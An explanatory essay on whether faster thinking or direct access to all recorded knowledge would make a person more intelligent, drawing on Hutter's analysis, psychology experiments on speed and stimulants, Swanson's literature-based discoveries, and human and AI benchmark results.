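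Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Hutter gives the example of colleagues who respond very slowly. If they responded faster, you would get more done and know more at each decision, as long as you had time to process their answers.

Instant access to all information is the extreme case of a fast environment. Hutter thinks it would usually improve decisions, and that one might call this an increase in intelligence. But an agent with limited computing power can search through and make use of only so much information, so the benefit should level off. A speedup would raise that limit by giving the agent more time for each fact, which is a reason to expect speed and direct access to help more together than separately.

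Hutter also describes a way, in principle, to tell a fast mind from a better one. If minds near the upper limit of intelligence differ only in speed and information, and humans are not far below that limit, then people could record a much faster society and understand it in slow motion. But a dog doesn't understand a human conversation however slowly it is played, and Hutter doubts that humans are so near the limit. The test would also be slow, because one day recorded from a society running a million times faster would take about 2,700 years to play back at human speed.

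### What a million-fold speedup buys

Extra computation improves decisions only if the thinker's method makes good use of it. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run, and that some reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems. On more realistic problems, especially ones that involve learning, they tend to stop improving before they reach the best answer.

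Even when a method keeps improving, the gain can be small. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking one move ahead means examining 35 positions, two moves means 35², and *d* moves means 35ᵈ, counting each player's turn as a move. A speedup of *s* therefore adds

log *s* / log 35

moves of depth. For a million this comes to 3.9, so a player who could search six moves ahead in the time available could now search about ten.

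A millionfold speedup helps more with other problems. When testing every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each added choice doubles the work. A million is about 2²⁰, so the faster mind can handle about 20 more choices in the same time. Multiplying two square tables of numbers by the school method takes work proportional to the cube of their width. The cube root of a million is 100, so the tables can be 100 times as wide.

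| How the work grows with size *n* | Example | What a million-fold speedup allows |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Checking each item in a list | A list a million times as long |
| *n*³ | Multiplying two square tables | Tables 100 times as wide |
| 2ⁿ | Testing all combinations of choices | 20 more choices |
| 35ⁿ | Searching every line of play in chess | About 4 more moves |

A better method can help as much as the speedup. In the best case, a chess program that skips lines it can prove irrelevant examines only about the square root of the number of positions, so a million-fold speedup lets it look nearly eight moves further ahead instead of four. The method matters even more when finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Someone with time to try all of the roughly 3.6 million orders for ten cities could handle 15 cities after a million-fold speedup. A method from 1962, which stores the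 best way of covering each subset of cities, solves the problem for 15 cities in about 7 million steps, so someone who knew it could handle 15 cities with little speedup.

Thinking faster doesn't help with some problems. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that a child can learn, and Hutter points out that no mind, however fast, could play it more intelligently. Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can solve them in every case, and Walsh notes that no increase in performance changes this. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence needn't solve undecidable problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

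Walsh also concedes that these calculations mostly describe the worst case. Much of AI uses shortcuts that usually work, and so do people. A grandmaster considers a few candidate moves and ignores the rest, so extra time might add more depth to a grandmaster's search than to an exhaustive one. It would help a beginner much less if the beginner kept examining the wrong moves. The benefit of a million-fold speedup depends on the problem and on what the thinker already knows how to do.

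### What counts as intelligence

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Yampolskiy observes that most IQ tests are timed, so a faster person would score higher. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also made speed part of practical intelligence. His *Fast Thinking* (1987) replies to John Searle, who argued that a person could follow a program's rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Following the rules by hand might take years for one answer. Dennett held that a mind isn't intelligent in practice, however complicated it is, if it can't work out what matters in its surroundings before they change. This standard is relative, as it is in Hutter's analysis, because the speed a mind needs depends on the world it lives in.

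Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter left speed out. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which Everitt and colleagues recommend because it applies equally to people and machines. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for more: one with a description ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight.

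The formula doesn't include time. The environment stays the same until the agent acts, so two agents that make the same choices get the same score even if one takes a second and the other a century. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it at any speed. Everitt and colleagues say that the definition measures what matters for control, because the more intelligent of two agents with conflicting goals will typically win. But in a world that changes while agents think, the agent that takes a century would lose to the one that takes a second, even though the definition rates them as equally intelligent.

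The AI researcher François Chollet proposed another definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. By this measure, a person who learned chess from the same 500 games in a thousandth of the time would be no more intelligent. They would be more intelligent if they used the time saved to study each game more closely and so needed only 50 games.

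Whether to call a sped-up person more intelligent is therefore partly a choice of words. Vinge, Walsh and Bostrom could agree on everything such a person would do and still describe it differently. Choosing a definition doesn't settle whether some truths are beyond human understanding, whether people differ in more than speed, memory and knowledge, or how much an ordinary person's answers improve with more time to think. Experiments can measure that improvement.

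## What happens when people are sped up or given more time?

Nobody can run a human brain 1,000 times faster, so experimenters make smaller changes. They use a drug to make people respond slightly sooner, play them a lecture at double speed, or give them longer to think. Only the extra thinking time comes close to showing what a much faster mind could do, because a chess player sped up 1,000 times would do an hour's thinking in 3.6 seconds, and an ordinary player can do the same amount by taking an hour.

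### Quick reactions and high scores

The oldest evidence compares people who already differ in speed. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that people who score well on intelligence tests tend to react faster. The average correlation between scores and reaction times on a single task was −0.24, according to *Processing speed, working memory, and executive functions* (Frischkorn, Schubert and Hagemann, 2019). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, here about 6%. When researchers combine several speed tasks, the correlation strengthens to between −0.40 and −0.50, or 16% to 25% of the variation.

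In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) gave 2,196 people in the west of Scotland two reaction-time tasks. In the simple task, people pressed a button when a zero appeared. In the choice task, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit on the screen.

| Age | People | Average choice reaction time | Average test score, out of 65 | Correlation of score with simple reaction time | Correlation of score with choice reaction time |
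|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 714 | 539 ms | 39 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | 813 | 623 ms | 36 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | 669 | 729 ms | 28 | −0.32 | −0.53 |

Their intelligence test allows ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each, which gives quick people an advantage. Studies that separate out the effect of time limits still find a correlation between speed and intelligence scores, though usually a weaker one.

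The 69-year-olds were about a third slower than the 30-year-olds and scored 11 points lower. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2019) analysed data from 223 adults aged 18 to 61 and found that differences in speed statistically accounted for the whole link between age and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. But ageing is an imperfect natural experiment in slowing people down, because it changes the brain in many ways at once, and the slowing may be an early symptom of the decline rather than its cause.

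The same doubt applies to people of the same age. Sheppard and Vernon report that shared genetic factors explain much of the correlation. Genes that build better nerve fibres, for example, might produce both quick reactions and good reasoning without either causing the other. Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, favour this kind of explanation. They also cite some evidence for a causal chain. In studies that followed children and adolescents, changes in nerve fibres seemed to drive changes in speed, which drove changes in working memory and then in reasoning. If that is right, growing up with a faster brain might help someone more than acquiring one as an adult.

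Working memory correlates with intelligence much more strongly than reaction time does, at 0.70 to 0.90 in the studies that Frischkorn and colleagues cite. A speedup alone would not change working memory capacity.

### Which part of a reaction is faster?

A reaction includes seeing the signal, deciding and moving a finger. Schubert and Frischkorn report that people with higher intelligence scores decide faster, but are not reliably faster at seeing or moving. In one study using three tasks, the timing of brain waves linked to evaluating a signal and choosing a response explained about 80% of the differences in intelligence, while the timing of earlier sensory waves explained none.

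The diffusion model, a standard mathematical model of simple decisions, separates these stages. Evidence for two possible answers builds up at an average rate *v*, the drift rate, with random noise on top. The person answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries, a distance *a* apart. If the process starts midway and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−av))

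average decision time = (a/2v) × (1 − e^(−av))/(1 + e^(−av)).

If *v* is 2 and *a* is 1.5, the person is right 95.3% of the time and takes about a third of a second to decide. If that mind ran 1,000 times faster, evidence and noise would both arrive 1,000 times faster, so the person would decide sooner but still be right 95.3% of the time.

| Change | Correct answers | Subjective time | Clock time |
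|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 0.34 s | 0.34 s |
| Speedup of 1,000 | 95.3% | 0.34 s | 0.34 ms |
| Speedup of 1,000, with boundaries twice as far apart | 99.8% | 0.75 s | 0.75 ms |
| No speedup, but twice the drift rate with the same noise | 99.8% | 0.19 s | 0.19 s |

In this model, speed improves accuracy only if the person uses the time saved to collect more evidence. In the last row, the quality of thought itself improves, because the person extracts more from each moment of thinking.

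Drift rates correlate with intelligence at 0.60 to 0.90 in the studies that Schubert and Frischkorn summarise, much more strongly than ordinary reaction times do. If high scorers' brains simply ran faster, they would differ in other ways too. Psychologists keep the noise at a fixed size when they fit the model, and on that scale a pure speedup would raise the drift rate, bring the boundaries closer together and shorten the time spent on seeing and moving. Of these, only drift rate correlates consistently with intelligence. This suggests that high scorers have some advantage other than a faster brain, though the evidence isn't conclusive because people can also move their boundaries by being more or less cautious.

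### The nicotine experiment

To find out whether speed causes intelligence, someone has to change a person's speed and test them again. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this with nicotine absorbed through the skin. In their double-blind experiment, 47 participants each took the tests both with nicotine and with a placebo.

The researchers measured speed with the Sternberg task, in which a person sees a short series of digits, then a single digit, and says whether it was in the series. Nicotine shortened people's reaction times. It also made the P3, a brain wave linked to evaluating a signal and updating memory, occur earlier. Its effect on intelligence test scores was not statistically significant. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues on the same experiment, gives the statistics.

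| Measure | F(1,43) | p | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 5.29 | .026 | .08 |
| P3 timing | 7.32 | .010 | .12 |
| Intelligence test score | 3.25 | .078 | .05 |

The p value is the chance of a difference at least this large if nicotine does nothing, and researchers usually want it below .05. The last column estimates the share of variation due to the drug. F values don't show the direction of an effect, so .078 could reflect a small benefit or a small harm. The estimate for intelligence is not far below the one for reaction time. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence, but 47 people are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

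The experiment also tested a speedup far smaller than a thousandfold. In the 2019 data on 223 adults, the average response on the Sternberg task took about 800 milliseconds with three digits and 960 with five. A drug that cut those times by 5% would save 40 to 48 milliseconds, a speedup of about 1.05. Reaching 1,000 would take about 135 such gains, each compounding on the last. If each gain added a fifth of an IQ point, the total would be 27 points, but an effect that small would be far too little to detect among 47 people, so the results are compatible with either a 27-point increase or none.

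Nicotine may make thinking worse as well as faster. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes a University of Copenhagen experiment on 24 non-smokers, in which the researcher concluded that people on nicotine answered faster but worse. In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, by contrast, people scored higher on a hard test of pattern reasoning in a session with smoking than in one without. That comparison is harder to trust, since people generally know whether they have just smoked, and regular smokers may do badly without a cigarette. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* limits the second problem by including only studies of non-smokers and of smokers who had gone without tobacco for at most two hours.

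### Good solvers are slower on hard problems

In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed data from 1,176 participants in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. The participants took an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles that became steadily harder. Those who solved more puzzles also took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72. If intelligence were mostly speed, people with high scores should be quicker at hard problems as well as easy ones.

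Good solvers could take longer on average simply because they reach harder puzzles, which take more time, while the test stops for anyone who gets five wrong in a row. To check this, Schirner and colleagues compared people on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other sixteen. Guessing might still explain part of the difference, since a weak solver who gets a hard puzzle right may have picked the answer quickly and been lucky.

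The researchers also built computer models of 650 participants' brains and connected each to a simulated decision circuit. When activity in different brain regions was less synchronised, the circuit settled on an answer sooner and made more mistakes. Greater synchrony gave the circuit more time to combine the evidence. A hard puzzle consists of smaller ones, and a solver has to delay the main decision until those are solved.

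So high scorers seem to spend more time where it helps. The study can't show that weaker solvers would catch up if they also took longer, because some of them may have stopped when they ran out of ideas.

### Drugs that make people try for longer

Stimulants provide a partial test, because they make people keep working on a problem. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 a placebo or a single dose of methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine or modafinil in each of four sessions, at least a week apart, so that everyone received all four. In each session, participants tried eight versions of the knapsack problem twice, choosing from items with different weights and values to pack the greatest value without exceeding a weight limit.

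An obvious method is to keep taking the item with the most value for its weight, but this often misses the best packing. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others weigh 5 each and are worth 7 each. The 6-kilogram item has the best ratio, but packing it leaves no room for either of the others, which would fit together and be worth 14. Bowman and colleagues rated each problem by how many items a person has to place correctly before the obvious method finds the best packing. That number is one in this example and ranged from zero to four in the experiment.

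People taking methylphenidate spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem than they did on the placebo, and moved items in or out about six more times. Dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds and seven moves. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not significant. The extra effort didn't improve results. People found the best packing about half the time, with no significant difference between drugs and placebo, and the average value they packed fell slightly on the drugs. The value gained per move fell as much as it would have if the problems had been 1.5 points harder on the zero-to-four difficulty scale.

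The four-minute limit affected only about 1% of attempts, so rushing doesn't explain the result. Bowman and colleagues found that people's first full knapsack was more random on the drugs, and that people who gained more per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug. The drugs made people search for longer but less systematically, so the result doesn't show that extra time is useless for such problems. It fits Hutter's point that extra computation helps only if the method uses it well.

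Chess players got more from their extra time. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) gave 39 male players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo on four different days. Each day, the players played twenty 15-minute games against a program matched to their strength. All three drugs made players think longer and run out of time more often. Over all 3,059 games, no drug improved results. After the researchers excluded the 183 games lost on time, players scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

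Klaus Lieb, who led the study, put the gain at about 0.05 points per game in ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017). That is roughly the advantage of playing White in every game. By the standard rating formula, it is worth about 35 rating points to a player who otherwise scores half the points. But leaving out games lost on time excludes the losses caused by slow play while still counting its benefit. It may also remove more of the long, difficult games from the drug days than from the placebo days, which would make the drugs look more effective than they are.

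Inverse's *Even Chess Leagues Have to Deal With Performance-Enhancing Drugs* quotes the researchers' view that the drugs "do not enhance the quality of thinking and decision-making per time unit". Players were more able or willing to spend time on a move. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, agree and compare the effect to a coach telling beginners to slow down. They doubt the effect would help elite players, who already know how to divide up their time. Tiredness may also matter. Twenty games can take five hours, and *Doping in chess*, a German review, notes that stimulants have larger effects on tired people.

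### Chess against the clock

Chess tournaments vary thinking time without any drug. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to find blunders by the same 23 grandmasters in slow games lasting hours and in rapid games. They made substantially more blunders, and larger ones, in the rapid games. They blundered no more often in rapid games played blindfold, without seeing the board, than in ordinary rapid games, so for them time mattered more than seeing the position.

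More time improves play even for people who have studied chess all their lives, but it does much less to change who is better than whom. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined tournaments of blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. That is less than 5% of the normal time, yet blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. Most of what separates a strong player from a weak one therefore shows in the first few seconds of looking at a position. Differences between players did shrink in blitz, though less so among stronger players, which means that extra time tends to help the better player more.

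Both studies compare whole formats, so neither shows what a second or third extra hour would add. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), by Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, examined chess endings with so few pieces that computers have worked out perfect play. It found that the difficulty of the position predicted mistakes better than either the player's skill or the time available.

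Players have a little over twenty times as long to think in slow chess as in blitz. That is between four and five doublings, whereas a speedup of 1,000 is about ten doublings. Chess is also a favourable case for extra thought, because everything a player needs to know is on the board.

### Faster lectures and faster reading

Speeding up a lecture gives listeners less time to think about each word. In *Learning in Double Time* (2022), Dillon Murphy and colleagues had 231 students watch two recorded lectures at 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times normal speed, then tested their comprehension straight afterwards and again a week later. Comprehension suffered little at speeds up to double, but fell at 2.5 times. Watching a lecture twice at double speed was no better overall than watching it once at normal speed, though it did help if the second viewing came just before the test.

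A lecture played at double speed delivers words about as fast as people read. A lecturer who speaks 150 words a minute reaches 300, and most educated adults read 200 to 400. Ordinary speech leaves listeners with time to spare, so they can still follow it when it is somewhat faster.

Keith Rayner, Elizabeth Schotter and colleagues reviewed the evidence on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016) and concluded that readers are unlikely to double or triple their speed, from about 250 words a minute to between 500 and 750, and still understand a text as well. Speed-reading courses often train people to move their eyes less, but eye movements take up only a small part of reading time, and most of the rest goes on recognising words and working out what sentences mean. Apps that flash up one word at a time save the eye movements but hurt comprehension, because readers can't look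 back at a sentence they have misunderstood. Skimming is still useful when someone wants only the gist or already knows the subject.

These limits apply when input speeds up but the mind runs at normal speed. They would not apply to someone whose whole mind ran faster, because that person would have as much subjective time for each word as before. We also can't learn much about that person from the finding that people press a button earlier on nicotine, because someone with a faster mind could think far more before pressing. The chess results are the best guide. An ordinary person with more time to think would make fewer mistakes, but would probably still lose to a grandmaster playing blitz.

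## What would direct access to recorded knowledge add?

A chess player can see everything the next move depends on, but a doctor with a puzzling patient often can't, because the fact that explains the symptoms may be in a journal the doctor has never opened. Extra thinking time won't supply that fact, but direct access to recorded information might. People use "direct access" to mean at least three different abilities, and each would leave a person with a different amount of work.

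| Grade of access | What happens | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instant search | The answer appears as soon as the person thinks of the question | Think of the question, then read and understand the answer |
| Delivery by implant | A device sends recorded information into the brain | Choose what to receive, then understand and remember it |
| Integrated memory | Everything on record is in the person's memory and comes to mind unasked | Notice which memories matter and work out what follows from them |

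Only integrated memory fits the thought experiment, in which a person recalls anything on record as easily as their own address. But people think of their address only when something prompts them, so a person who knew everything ever written would still depend on the right fact coming to mind at the right moment.

### Fish oil and magnesium

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for a disease without seeing a patient or running an experiment. Bekhuis (2006) points out in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that Swanson wasn't a physician.

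The disease was Raynaud's, in which cold or stress cuts off much of the blood flow to the fingers and toes. Some researchers had reported that the blood of Raynaud's patients was abnormally thick, and diet researchers had reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. Neither group cited the other, and hardly anyone had cited both together. Swanson read both sets of articles and concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) reports that the first clinical trial found a benefit two years later. The title is Swanson's name for a conclusion that follows from published facts but that nobody has yet drawn in print.

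In 1988 Swanson connected magnesium deficiency with migraine through eleven links. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a slow wave of reduced activity that crosses the brain's surface, and other researchers suspected that spreading depression was involved in migraine attacks. By 1996 more than twelve research groups had reported either a magnesium deficiency in migraine or an improvement when patients took magnesium.

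Both arguments have the same form. One set of articles links A to B, another links B to C, so A may affect C. This doesn't prove the connection, because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's instead of a cause. Swanson and Smalheiser wanted only to point out connections worth testing. *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020) observes that eleven links are less likely to mislead than one.

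The same method can reveal possible dangers. Doctors had some evidence that the painkiller indomethacin protected people against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that the drug might make patients' thinking worse, and they alerted neuroscientists.

### Why the gains could be large

The first two literatures were both small. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) counts 1,273 records with Raynaud's in the title and 153 with fish oil, up to November 1985. If each had a 200-word abstract, someone reading 240 words a minute could read all the abstracts in about 20 hours.

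The hard part was knowing which two literatures to compare. According to Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, medicine's standard subject index lists 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances, which makes over 300 million pairs. At a minute a pair, checking them all would take about 580 years without a break, or about three weeks at a speedup of 10,000. A reader with integrated memory wouldn't need to check the pairs, because reading that a patient's blood was too thick would bring to mind fish oil and whatever else the reader knew about thick blood.

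A team can't easily do the same. Suppose new ideas come from combining two old ones, and a hundred specialists divide all the old ideas equally between them. For only about 1% of the possible pairs does any one specialist know both ideas. The other 99% will be combined only if two specialists happen to discuss the right things. One person with integrated memory would know both ideas in every pair. A thousand ordinary people have an advantage over one fast thinker because they know different things, and integrated memory would remove most of that advantage.

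### A thousand better-connected candidates

But most pairs of ideas are worthless, and someone who knew everything would have to choose among far more pairs. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible connections with Raynaud's by how many links they shared with it. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, and in the list for migraine, magnesium ranked 166th. A second, statistical measure ranked them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th.

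Counting links is a crude method, and a good physician could quickly dismiss many of the candidates ranked above fish oil. But that takes medical judgement, which access alone doesn't provide. Swanson and Smalheiser say that recognising a meaningful connection requires a high level of expertise in the subject.

The link between magnesium and migraine was also less new than it first looked. In 1973 a German doctor named Vosgerau had reported stopping migraine attacks in ten patients with injections of a magnesium compound. Other researchers cited the article only twice in the next fifteen years. As late as 1987, a search of medical titles for "migraine" and "magnesium" found only this article. Instant search would therefore have led anyone who looked up the two words together to the article, but hardly anyone had a reason to do so.

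After Swanson published the eleven links, researchers noticed the older work. Vosgerau's article and two others from before 1988 had received two citations in total. Over the next ten years they received about 57, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson. Swanson suspected that doctors had ignored the result because they knew too little about how magnesium could affect migraine. If so, someone with integrated memory in 1973 might also have ignored Vosgerau's ten patients, even after recalling them.

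Later results were more modest. Four decades later, EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still describes the evidence for supplements such as fish oil as preliminary. *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* calls Swanson's kind of search a niche activity that has not dramatically accelerated science. Bekhuis found that, twenty years after the first discovery, developers still tested software for such searches mostly by checking whether it could rediscover Swanson's original connections.

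This record is evidence against expecting access alone to produce many cures. It is weaker evidence about a mind that understood what it had read, because much of that software matched words or index terms and left people to work out what the matches meant. Experiments can test whether language models do better.

### Years of study

Integrated memory would also save the years people spend learning what others already know. As discoveries accumulate, each generation must learn more before it can add anything new, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, found signs of both in US patent records.

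From 1975 to 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The age figure is the least certain, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter wasn't a random sample.

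Any one of these trends could have another cause. But longer study would normally broaden people's knowledge, so when people study for longer and still end up more specialised, the most likely reason is that there is more to learn.

Jones found, surprisingly, that people in fields with more accumulated knowledge don't start inventing any later than people in other fields. Jones attributes this to career choice. If one field demanded many more years of study for the same income, fewer people would enter it until its rewards rose. Jones's model predicts that people will invest about equally in education across fields, and that those in more demanding fields will learn a narrower part of their field and work in larger teams. The patents fit these predictions.

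Specialists also find it hard to change direction. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) described a study by Hill and colleagues of researchers who did. The further their new work was from their old work, the less impact it tended to have. This penalty was steeper in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and steeper still in the 2010s.

Shortening training would help, but not enormously. Someone who finishes training at 30 and retires at 65 has 35 years for research. If integrated memory let them start at 20, they would have 45, or 29% more. Being able to work in any field without retraining could matter more.

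The invention of the microprocessor illustrates both the benefit and a limit of direct access to recorded knowledge. Jones retells how Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed its architecture but didn't know how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin, who joined them, was probably the only person in the world who knew how. Someone with all recorded knowledge could have skipped many such searches for a collaborator. But if only Faggin knew the method, much of it was probably unrecorded, and direct access wouldn't have supplied it.

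### How much faster would research go?

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another. The model is about machines taking over some of the tasks, but the same mathematics applies to tasks that direct access would make effortless. If a share γ of the tasks becomes free, and the money saved goes to the remaining ones, the equations imply that progress speeds up by a factor of at most

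1/(1 − γ)^(1 + 1/|θ|).

Here θ is a negative number whose magnitude measures how strongly the tasks slow one another down. As that magnitude grows, the exponent falls toward 1 and the formula approaches Amdahl's law.

| Share of research spent finding and learning what is known | Speedup with the tightest bottlenecks | Speedup if θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |

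These figures cover only the effort saved. They leave out ideas that nobody would have had without the access, which are the better reason to expect large gains. Jones similarly argues that AI's ability to pool knowledge from many fields may help it exceed human limits on creativity. But in the talk he also says that choosing a promising material or protein is often the beginning of a research project, with many tasks still to do.

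Access through summaries would have different effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that condenses existing knowledge before people combine it into new ideas. People have less to process, but they lose whatever the AI filters out, including facts that would have proved valuable later. In the model, better AI helps when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but can slow innovation in between. The result is theoretical, but summaries could plausibly omit useful facts. A short summary of Raynaud's research in 1985, for example, might well have left out the thickness of the blood.

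### Reading everything

A fast enough reader could get some of this access just by reading. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens of text, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would need about 214,000 years to read them.

| Speedup | Clock time to read it all | Subjective time |
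|---|---|---|
| None | 214,000 years | 214,000 years |
| 1,000 | 214 years | 214,000 years |
| 10,000 | 21 years | 214,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11 weeks | 214,000 years |

Nobody would need to read the whole collection, which covers 119 languages and dialects and includes a great deal of computer code. Suppose a single field consists of 100,000 papers of 6,000 words each. An ordinary person reading without a break would need nearly five years to finish them, but someone 10,000 times as fast would need a little over four hours.

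A person can read something without retaining it, though. At 5 bits a word, the rate used earlier for typing, 27 trillion words carry about 17,000 gigabytes. That is a third of the 50,000 gigabytes that Zheng and Meister give as an upper bound on the information in the brain's connections, which they call a vast overestimate. Repetition in the text would reduce the total. Even so, it isn't clear that a human brain has room for everything on record, and a person who spent 214,000 subjective years reading would forget most of it long before finishing.

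The fast reader could look things up again. At a speedup of 10,000, half an hour in a library would take 0.18 seconds of clock time, if the books were in a form that allowed reading at that speed. This would look like instant search to everyone else, but the reader would still experience half an hour in a library, and would first have to think of something to look up. Speed can therefore provide instant search, but it provides integrated memory only to the extent that the reader remembers what they read.

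### Search without expertise

Three tests suggest how much people can do when they have plenty of recorded information but have to look it up. *GPQA* (David Rein and colleagues, 2023) tested two groups on 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People in the first group had, or were working towards, doctorates in the relevant field, and those in the second were equally qualified in other fields. The second group could use the whole web except AI assistants, and spent over half an hour on a typical question.

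The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the outsiders 34%. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know, the outsiders knew or found the answer to about 12% of the questions, compared with about 53% for the experts.

The web probably contained most of the facts these outsiders needed. They lacked the background to tell which facts mattered and how to combine them, and half an hour is too short to acquire a physicist's training. These questions make the problem look larger than it usually is, because their writers deliberately made them hard to look up. Search works far better for everyday questions.

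OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests a different skill, with 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find. A typical question asks for a conference paper whose first author studied at one university and whose fourth author studied at another. Checking a suggested paper takes a few minutes, but finding it could mean looking up thousands of authors. People could give up after two hours, and they gave up on 71% of the questions. Of the answers they found, 86% were right, so they solved about a quarter overall.

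Integrated memory should help greatly with BrowseComp, because answering its questions takes little understanding once the facts are gathered. It should help less with GPQA, where experts missed a third of the questions in their own fields.

AI systems have since far exceeded these human scores. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 92% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 GPQA questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84% on BrowseComp in February 2026.

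The third test gave reference materials to people who did have relevant training. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study in *Science* that compared generalist physicians with an AI system called MAI-DxO on simulated patients. Both had to decide what to ask and which tests to order before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time and the AI 83%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 47% and 80%. In Microsoft's earlier study of the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), physicians worked without outside resources and averaged 20% on cases from the same journal. Reference materials may explain some of the difference between 20% and 36%, but the two groups of physicians may have differed in other ways.

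Reference materials help a physician check a suspicion, but the physician has to think of a rare disease before looking it up. A language model is trained on medical text, so it can suggest an unusual diagnosis without anyone searching for it. In that respect it is more like a person with integrated memory than a person with a library. The AI also differed from the physicians in how it reasoned and how many possibilities it could work through, so the gap between 36% and 83% on the hard cases doesn't measure the effect of access alone.

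### Can an implant get around the limit?

One way to look things up faster would be to connect the brain directly to a computer through a brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from a brain or writes signals into it. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, argued in 2018 that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow to communicate with computers. On this view, a faster connection would let people work with AI almost as if it were part of themselves.

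Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. They predict that an implant in Musk's brain would communicate at about 10 bits per second, the same rate they estimate for ordinary behaviour, and that a telephone would work as well. They suggest that people feel they have much more to express because they could think any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and can easily mistake this for being able to think all of them at once.

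Musk's complaint is mainly about getting information out of the brain, while direct access depends on getting it in. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that the eyes already send the brain millions of bits per second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. A faster supply of data wouldn't make anyone learn faster unless the parts of the brain that extract its meaning also improved.

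Bostrom adds that brains, unlike computers, don't store information in a shared format. Each person's idea of thick blood depends on connections that formed during that person's life, so the signals that evoke it in one brain might not evoke it in another. An implant could avoid this problem by using language, which people share. The user would then have to understand the sentences one at a time, as a reader does.

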